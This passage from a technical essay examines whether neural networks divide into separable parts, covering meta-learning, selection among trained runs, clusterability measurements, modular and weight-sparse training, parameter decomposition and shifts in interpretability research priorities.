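With enough data from one country, the two versions fit equally well. Suppose new data then come from a more mountainous country, where high altitudes are more common but altitude affects temperature in the same way. If altitude and temperature each have ten possible values, the version that starts with altitude needs changes only to the 9 free numbers that describe how common each altitude is. In the other version, both parts generally have to change, and together they contain 99 free numbers.

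Let L₁ be the probability that the altitude-first version gives to the new data as it adapts to them one example at a time, and let L₂ be the same for the other version. A version that adapts quickly gets a higher value. The outer loop adjusts a number γ to minimise

R = −log[σ(γ)L₁ + (1 − σ(γ))L₂]

Here σ turns γ into a weight between 0 and 1 for the altitude-first version. The slope of R with respect to γ is

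σ(γ) − σ(γ + log L₁ − log L₂)

If γ starts at 0, the two versions have equal weight. If L₁ is 20 times L₂, the slope is 0.5 − 0.952, or about −0.45, so gradient descent raises γ, which gives more weight to the altitude-first version. In Bengio and colleagues' experiments, repeated shifts moved σ(γ) close to 1, which corresponds to the correct causal direction.

In a harder version of the experiment, the model received two blends of the variables, produced by a rotation, and had an adjustable rotation of its own. Training this rotation for speed of adaptation was enough to make it separate the variables again. This result is more important for modularity because the model learned to unmix its inputs, and the reward came from performance after a shift.

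However, the available structures were very limited. The researchers supplied both versions in the first experiment, and the second experiment had only one angle to learn. The reward also depended on which part of the world changed. If each shift had changed how common each temperature was and left the probability of each altitude given the temperature unchanged, the same objective would have favoured the other version. Altenberg's point about alignment applies here too, in a form that gradient descent can act on.

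Later work applied meta-learning to much larger models. Lake and Baroni (2023), in *Human-like systematic generalization through a meta-learning neural network*, trained a standard Transformer on many small invented languages. For each language, the model had to infer word meanings from a few examples and then interpret new combinations. It became about as accurate as people, but still failed when the answers had to be longer than those in training. The study measured behaviour and did not establish that the network had become modular, so meta-learning can reward the usual benefit of modularity without necessarily producing a modular structure.

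In *Discovering modular solutions that generalize compositionally*, Schug, Kobayashi and colleagues (2024) identified conditions under which meta-learning recovers the underlying modules. They studied tasks that each combine a few modules from a common set. A network that could generate its weights from such combinations recovered the modules, up to a linear mixture, without training on every possible combination. The training tasks had to include every module and connect the modules through overlapping combinations, and the network could not have too much spare capacity. Even under these conditions, the recovered modules could still be blended in the way that separates the mixed solution from the four-channel network.

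### Choosing among trained networks

Most developers do not use meta-learning to choose a network's structure, but they do compare training runs. They try different architectures, penalties and random seeds, save copies of the weights at several points during training, and keep what works best. If they test these candidates on out-of-distribution data, the results affect which network they choose.

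Choosing one of 64 finished runs supplies at most 6 bits of information, because 64 is 2⁶. In the four-function network, it would take 768 bits to decide independently whether each of the 768 cross-connections between two hidden layers should be present. Selection among 64 runs therefore cannot assemble a modular network from arbitrary wiring, and can pick one out only if training already produces such networks fairly often. If one run in 64 gives a modular network, the chance that a batch of 64 contains at least one is about 63%. If only one run in a million does, the chance is less than 0.01%.

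The likely improvement in OOD performance is also modest. If scores follow a normal distribution, the best of 64 networks will on average score about 2.3 standard deviations above the mean. For D'Amour and colleagues' image classifiers, that would mean about 25% accuracy on heavily pixelated images, compared with an average of about 20%. The effect on modularity would be smaller still. If modularity and OOD scores had a correlation of 0.3, the chosen network would on average be only 0.7 standard deviations more modular than the mean.

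Choosing a training method can have a much larger effect with fewer bits. Deciding whether to use an L1 penalty takes a single bit, yet training with the penalty more than tripled the median specialisation of the last hidden-layer weights in Shi and colleagues' networks. Such choices also accumulate, because later projects can reuse a successful method, whereas a lucky seed is useful only while people keep the network it produced. If developers keep the methods that generalise best, the OOD benefits of modularity could influence which methods survive, and therefore how modular future networks are.

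Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz (2020), in *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization*, showed that comparisons between training methods depend heavily on how developers tune and select models. They tested methods for training image classifiers to work in new domains, such as sketches after training on photographs. Many of these methods had appeared to beat ordinary training, but ordinary training did about as well as the best of them when every method received the same amount of tuning and the same rule for choosing settings. They also compared three such rules, which used held-out data from the training domains, held out one training domain at a time, or used the test domain itself. They rejected the third rule as a valid way to benchmark methods because it requires access to the test domain, and asked researchers who report such results to label them clearly.

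Selecting on familiar data can discard the networks that generalize best. In *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets* (2023), Teney, Lin and colleagues trained varied classifiers on datasets that included tissue images from different hospitals. In some cases, classifiers that did better on data from the familiar source did worse on data from a new one. In those cases, keeping only the best performers on familiar data would have rejected the most robust classifiers. If those classifiers were also the most modular, such selection would work against modularity.

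Selecting on OOD scores avoids this problem for the shifts the developer tests, but those shifts are then no longer a fair test of how the network handles new ones. *Rethinking the Evaluation Protocol of Domain Generalization* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) identifies selection on test-domain data as one way information about that domain leaks into the result, and recommends evaluating on several test domains. A developer who chooses networks by their scores on sketches has reason to expect good performance on other sketches, and perhaps on paintings. The scores provide much less evidence about performance on images from a broken camera, and any structure that would help only with such images has had no influence on the choice.

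## Predicting whether AI systems can be taken apart

OOD performance has no effect on an ordinary training run, so if such a run has divided a network into parts, one of the indirect influences must be responsible. The influences should produce divisions in different places, so we can tell them apart by experiment.

| Influence | Where splits should appear | What should strengthen them | What would count against it |
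|---|---|---|---|
| Simplicity and flatness | Between nonlinear computations that have few intermediate results in common | Tasks with separate inputs; spare units | Modular solutions turn out no flatter than mixed ones with the same loss and the same number of active units |
| Order of learning | Between a common core and the parts specific to each task, more than between tasks | Subtasks that recur in many examples; small starting weights | Changing how often a subtask recurs makes no difference to which units handle it |
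| Penalties and noise | Between functions that depend on different inputs, mostly in later layers | Noise that grows with activity; L1 penalties; data with every extreme combination | The same splits appear without the penalty or noise |
| Interference between tasks | Between tasks that push the same weights in opposite directions | Few units; frequent conflict | Removing the conflict from the gradients leaves the splits unchanged |
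| Changing goals and meta-learning | Between what changed and what stayed the same | Many different changes, each affecting one part of the task | Changes that affect everything at once produce equally clear splits |
| Choosing among trained networks | Wherever separation helps on the shifts that developers test | Large differences between candidates; reuse of successful methods | Modularity has no correlation with scores on those shifts |

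A useful experiment on these predictions changes one condition and keeps the rest the same. Finding modules in one finished network tests none of them, since every row allows for modules somewhere. If two tasks need the same intermediate results and never push a weight in opposite directions, the rows on order of learning and interference both predict a good deal of sharing. If a large network trained without penalties or noise still kept the two tasks apart, that would be strong evidence against both explanations.

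### What varied separately in training

Most of the rows lead to a simpler prediction, that training tends to separate things that varied separately in the training data. Two things vary separately if the data include cases where one changes and the other stays the same. The two thermometers did not vary separately, and gradient descent mixed them until some training examples had independent readings. Noise divided the four-function network into channels only when there were enough examples to show that each output depended on a single input.

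Predictions that a network will not separate two things are more reliable than predictions that it will. If the two never varied separately in training, the training error does not favor separating them, however useful that would be later. But separate variation is often not enough. The networks that had to draw a spot at a given position still mixed horizontal and vertical position, even though the two varied separately almost everywhere.

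Filan and colleagues tested something close to this prediction. They squeezed two handwritten digits into one image. In one dataset, the two digits always matched and the network had to name the digit. In the other, the digits were independent and the network had to give the last digit of their sum. Networks trained on independent digits had more clearly grouped wiring relative to shuffled copies of themselves, but not on the absolute score. In a similar test with small convolutional networks, both scores were modestly higher for independent digits. The results favour the prediction, though the two tasks also differed in difficulty, with accuracies of about 99% for matching digits and 92% for independent ones.

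### An agent's goals and its knowledge of the world

The hope behind the 2022 project was that an agent's goals might occupy their own part of the network, where people could find and change them. A separate part for goals could help out-of-distribution, because an agent with a new goal in a familiar world could keep its knowledge and replace only the goal. But training responds only to performance on the training data, so this benefit does not make such a part more likely to form. That depends on whether goals and knowledge varied separately during training.

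In a building with 20 junctions, a delivery robot that always takes parcels to the kitchen can succeed by learning one turn for each junction. Those turns depend on both the floor plan and the destination, but the robot does not have to represent either one separately. If it learns only the turns, it has no separate record of the destination that someone could change to send it to the library instead.

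Now suppose that the building stays the same and only the destination changes between training trips. The robot receives one of ten destinations as a signal. Learning every turn separately would mean learning 200 turns, but knowledge of a corridor on the way to one room could help with trips to the others. In this case there is some reason to expect the goal to be separate from knowledge of the world.

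If the robot receives no signal and has to discover each new goal from its errors, its weights have to store the goal. In the two-digit experiment with the changing goal ax + by, a and b are the goal, and the knowledge is the ability to read the digits. When the goal changes, only two output weights have to change, even if the last hidden layer represents x + y and x − y instead of x and y separately. Varying the goal can therefore separate it from the knowledge while the information about the two digits remains mixed.

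However, locating the goal is easier than interpreting it. If a = 3 and b = 1, the output weights are 3 and 1 in the network with separate units, but 2 and 1 in the mixed one. Someone who did not know about the mixture would infer the wrong goal from the mixed network's weights.

Training with one fixed goal in many different worlds is less promising. The goal never varies, so training can build it into any number of places. It might still end up in a common pathway, because a computation that helps in every world should grow quickly. But that pathway could also contain knowledge shared by all the worlds. Changing the goal and the world together is no better. If the robot always goes to the kitchen in one building and the library in another, its training gives no way to separate habits tied to the building from habits tied to the goal.

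Ordinary text may come closer to a setting where goals vary and the world stays fixed, since writers with very different aims describe the same cities and the same laws of physics. A language model might therefore represent a writer's aims separately from the facts, though this is a guess. Those aims would belong to the writers whose text the model predicts, and any goals the model itself had might be represented elsewhere.

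Even a completely separate goal part could be hard to use. In *Structure and Representation in Neural Networks*, Filan (2024) examined networks trained to predict reward in CoinRun, a video game in which the player has to reach a coin. Because these networks only predicted reward, they resemble a goal part that someone has already isolated. They had a low test loss but did not adequately represent the game's relevant features, and they badly mispredicted reward out-of-distribution. In one test, Filan gradually altered a game image to raise the predicted reward. After 128 steps, the image was almost entirely random-looking pixels, and the network predicted a reward of 1,401. Standard interpretability tools did not clearly show what the networks were computing.

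### Specialised, weakly connected or separately editable

People often call networks modular based on quite different findings. Some studies, like Han and colleagues', find specialised neurons (functional modularity), while others find weakly connected groups of units (structural modularity).

A developer who wants to edit one part of a network without changing the rest needs that part to have a narrow interface. The part has to affect the rest of the network through only a few signals, and those signals have to keep their meaning when the part's internals change.

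Neither specialised neurons nor weak connections guarantee this. A single connection between two groups might carry a number that the second group uses in a dozen calculations. The groups would look almost separate in the wiring, but an edit that changed the scale of that number would disrupt all twelve calculations. An interface can also be narrow even with many connections. Béna and Goodman's networks had thousands of connections available for a one-bit message.

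The direct test is to predict how changing one part will affect everything else, then make the change and check the prediction. Researchers do this much less often than they silence neurons or group weights, so most of the evidence about large networks concerns specialisation and wiring.

### Measurements of ordinary networks

Filan and colleagues' absolute score, the normalised cut, takes the share of each group's connection strength that leads outside the group and adds these shares across groups. With four equal groups and uniform connections, 75% of each group's connection strength would lead outside it, so the normalised cut would be 3.

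*Pruned Neural Networks Are Surprisingly Modular* (2020), which Filan and colleagues' study later replaced, gives a sense of the size of the effect. It pruned fully connected networks, removing the weakest 90% of their weights during a final phase of training. The table converts the paper's four-group totals for handwritten digits into an average per group.

| Network | Connection strength leading outside an average group |
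|---|---|
| Before training | 58–61% |
| After training and pruning | 50% |
| The same networks with shuffled weights | 51% |
| After training with dropout and pruning | 46% |
| The same networks with shuffled weights | 51% |

The groups in the trained networks were usually more separate than those in any of 320 shuffled copies, so the difference was seldom due to chance. But half of a typical group's connection strength still went outside the group. The paper describes the networks as "still rather monolithic in an absolute sense".

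Larger networks gave mixed results. Filan and colleagues tested six image classifiers trained on ImageNet, and each was more clusterable than at least 99 of 100 shuffled copies. But the medium-sized classifiers they trained on CIFAR-10 were usually no more clusterable than their shuffled copies, except with particular combinations of dropout and pruning. Filan later said that when the group repeated its experiments with a different measure of modularity, it found no more modularity than expected by chance. In the 2022 project, too, results depended on the measure used, and measures based on weights and on derivatives could give conflicting results about whether the same network was modular.

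The 2020 paper also reports on ten networks that memorised 3,000 images of random pixels, each with an arbitrary label. After pruning, each network was more clusterable than all 320 of its shuffled copies. Networks that failed to learn random data mostly showed no such effect. The random images had no separate subtasks for modules to handle, so grouped wiring can be a by-product of fitting any kind of data. Grouped wiring is therefore weak evidence that a network has divided its task into meaningful parts.

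Filan's thesis tested whether the groups of neurons that an algorithm found had recognisable roles, by checking whether each group was important to performance and whether its neurons responded to consistent features of the input. Some groups passed these tests and others did not.

Golechha, Chaudhary and colleagues (2025), in *Modular Training of Neural Networks aids Interpretability*, used a measure that is easier to interpret. They divide a layer's input and output units into matching groups and calculate

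C = sum of squared weights inside groups / sum of all squared weights

With k equal groups, C is about 1/k for random weights and 1 for completely separate groups. For an ordinary image classifier trained on CIFAR-10, the best two groups the researchers found had a C of about 0.6, compared with 0.5 for random weights. About 40% of the squared weight therefore ran between the groups, which the researchers call "highly enmeshed". Grouping weights by how similarly they changed during training helped only slightly. The researchers report similar results for Pythia-70m, a small language model.

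### How specialised neurons can have tangled wiring

These measurements seem to conflict with the specialised neurons that Han and colleagues found. The mixed solution to the four-function task shows how both can be true. Suppose that one layer computes a = x₁ + x₂ and b = x₁ − x₂, and two ReLU units in the next layer compute

h₁ = ReLU(½a + ½b) and h₂ = ReLU(½a − ½b)

The units in the second layer are perfectly specialised, since h₁ depends only on x₁ and h₂ only on x₂. If h₁ feeds only the first function and h₂ only the second, silencing either unit damages one function and leaves the other intact. But all four weights between the layers have the same size, so C is exactly 0.5 however we pair the units, which means the connections are no more separate than chance.

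The two kinds of study also cover different amounts of the network. Han and colleagues' clearest results are about the most influential 0.1% of neurons. If those neurons were completely isolated from one another, a score computed over all the weights would hardly change.

In a Transformer, a low C may partly reflect an arbitrary choice of coordinates. Each layer reads from a shared list of numbers and adds to it. A developer could rotate that list, as in the change from x₁ and x₂ to a and b, and adjust the weights on either side to compensate. The model's outputs would stay the same, apart from details of how it rescales the list, but different weights would be large, so C could change a good deal.

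No one has yet applied both methods to the same large model. Golechha and colleagues measured small networks, while Han and colleagues' models had at least 24 billion parameters.

### Training networks to come apart

Developers can also reward separation directly. Golechha and colleagues divided the units into groups before training and subtracted a multiple of C from the loss, which moves weight inside the groups. A one-layer Transformer trained this way solved an arithmetic task completely with a C of 1. When the researchers extracted circuits for each type of image in CIFAR-10, those from ordinary networks had on average 61% more parameters than those from networks trained this way.

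They also tested the groups one at a time. In one CIFAR-10 network with four groups, a single group was necessary and sufficient for recognising deer. They then fine-tuned GPT-2 on Wikipedia text and checked whether each group could make the right prediction while the other three were off. No group could do this alone for about 30% of the examples in the ordinary model, compared with about 1% in the model trained for separation.

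It is less clear that the groups performed different functions. *Sparse Competition during Training For the Emergence of Specialized Modules* (Rossigneux and Haroun, 2026) cites a later version of the same study as finding that the groups did not reliably become more specialised than groups in ordinary networks. Separate wiring may have produced several partial copies of the same computation, which would also explain why one group is often enough.

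Rossigneux and Haroun make groups of neurons compete instead. For each image, only the group with the strongest activity stays on, and only that group learns from the error. Two extra loss terms encourage a clear winner for each image and roughly equal use of all the groups. Neither term uses the images' labels.

In an image classifier with four groups in one layer, this reduced accuracy by about one percentage point, from 58.8% to 57.8%. The information that the winning group's identity gave about the type of image rose from 3% to 47% of the maximum possible with four groups. Similar types of image, such as different breeds of dog, tended to activate the same group. Competition in an earlier layer reduced accuracy more, which fits Shi and colleagues' finding that early layers benefit from sharing.

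The groups were still far from separately editable. Switching one off lowered accuracy by 22 points on the types of image it usually handled and by 11 points on the others. This 11-point gap was hardly larger than the 10.6-point gap in an ordinary network that the researchers divided into four arbitrary blocks. In the next layer, the gap was 18 points with competition and 7 points in the ordinary network. Rossigneux and Haroun also trained networks in which all four groups competed but stayed on. These groups specialised too, but the networks performed much worse when only the winning group stayed on, because training had never required any group to work alone.

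In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (November 2025), Gao and colleagues at OpenAI trained language models with almost all weights set to zero, so that each neuron had only a few connections. They then removed everything not needed for a particular task, such as closing a string in code with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. The remaining circuits were about 16 times smaller than those from ordinary models that predict text equally well, and people could often follow them connection by connection.

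At a given size, models with more zero weights predict text less well. Larger models improve this trade-off, but the researchers had difficulty going beyond tens of millions of non-zero weights while keeping the circuits understandable. A small circuit for one task may also overlap with the circuits for others, so a developer who edits a neuron in the quotation-mark circuit would have to check where else the model uses it.

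### Finding parts that cross the wiring

Methods that decompose the weights themselves look for parts in networks that nobody trained to be modular. The mixed solution again shows why this could work. Four weights lead from x₁ and x₂ to a and b. We can group them by input, so that one component contains both weights from x₁ and the other both weights from x₂. Removing the second component then changes nothing whenever x₂ is zero.

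These components are also better units for editing. Doubling only the weight from x₁ to a disrupts the second function, but doubling the whole x₁ component gives a = 2x₁ + x₂ and b = 2x₁ − x₂. Half of a + b is now 2x₁, as the engineer intended, and half of a − b is still x₂.

*Interpretability in Parameter Space* introduced a method for finding such components automatically, but it was slow and sensitive to its settings. In *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (2025), Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey developed a more practical version. It writes each table of weights as a sum of simple components, and a second network estimates how important each component is for each input, from 0 to 1. The method then multiplies every component by

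m = g + (1 − g)r

where g is the estimated importance and r is a random number between 0 and 1. A component with g = 1 always keeps its full strength, while one with g = 0 can have any strength from zero to full. Training requires the network's output to stay the same whatever the random numbers are, and penalises high importance. The result is a set of components of which each input needs only a few.

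The new version recovered the known components of small test networks more accurately and could handle slightly larger networks, though these were still tiny compared with a modern language model.

Nonlinear functions make these components harder to edit. Suppose that a passes through a ReLU and the engineer doubles the x₁ component. If x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 2, the output of the ReLU rises from 3 to 4. If x₁ = 1 and x₂ = −2, it stays at 0. The effect of editing the first component therefore depends on the second input. Even if the engineer can safely remove a component when it is unimportant, they can't necessarily predict the effects of changing it.

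### Why difficult explanations do not rule out parts

*Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) describes a change of direction at Anthropic. The company's interpretability team had long aimed to understand networks completely by decomposing them into interpretable components and describing how these interact. This has proved difficult, and the team now puts more of its effort into work that could help with AI safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, such as monitoring models' internal activity and tracing the causes of unwanted behaviour. Google DeepMind's interpretability team had already moved away from ambitious reverse-engineering, as *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Smith et al., 2025) explains. Callum McDougall, from the 2022 modularity project, co-wrote that post.

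A network could consist entirely of clean parts and still be too large to explain, so this need not mean that networks have no clean parts. If a network had a million parts and each took ten minutes to examine, one person would need more than 80 years of full-time work, not counting the time to study how the parts interact. Lindsey also gives reasons for the change that don't depend on whether such parts exist. Models now do more of their reasoning without writing it down, which makes it urgent to monitor their internal activity, and recent incidents require investigation.

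The tools may also have been at fault. *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an essay by Cammarata from the interpretability company Goodfire, revisits InceptionV1, an image classifier that helped convince researchers that neurons combine unrelated concepts. Early researchers could interpret almost none of the neurons in its last layer, which Cammarata blames on weak tools and flaws in the network's design. With ordinary improvements to the design, and no change in size or training data, 99–100% of those neurons became easy to interpret.

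Cammarata also gives a preliminary estimate for the language model Qwen3-32B. When positive and negative activity were treated separately, roughly 90% of cases had one main job and another 7% had two related ones. In 2023, a project Cammarata started at OpenAI found only about 1.7% of a model's neurons interpretable. The two figures are not directly comparable because the models and standards differ, but such a large change makes earlier failures to find interpretable parts poor evidence that the parts were missing. Cammarata calls the essay a working hypothesis, and the percentages depend on what counts as one job.

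Neurons that each have one job are specialised, but they may not be separable. The units h₁ and h₂ would pass the same test, although changing the layer before them could disrupt both functions. The labels also come from text that researchers have examined. *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026), a response to Goodfire's work, notes that a major reason for studying these networks is to predict their behaviour in new situations. A neuron that responds only to ships in the examined text may have another effect on very different text, and editing the neuron because of its label could change that effect too.
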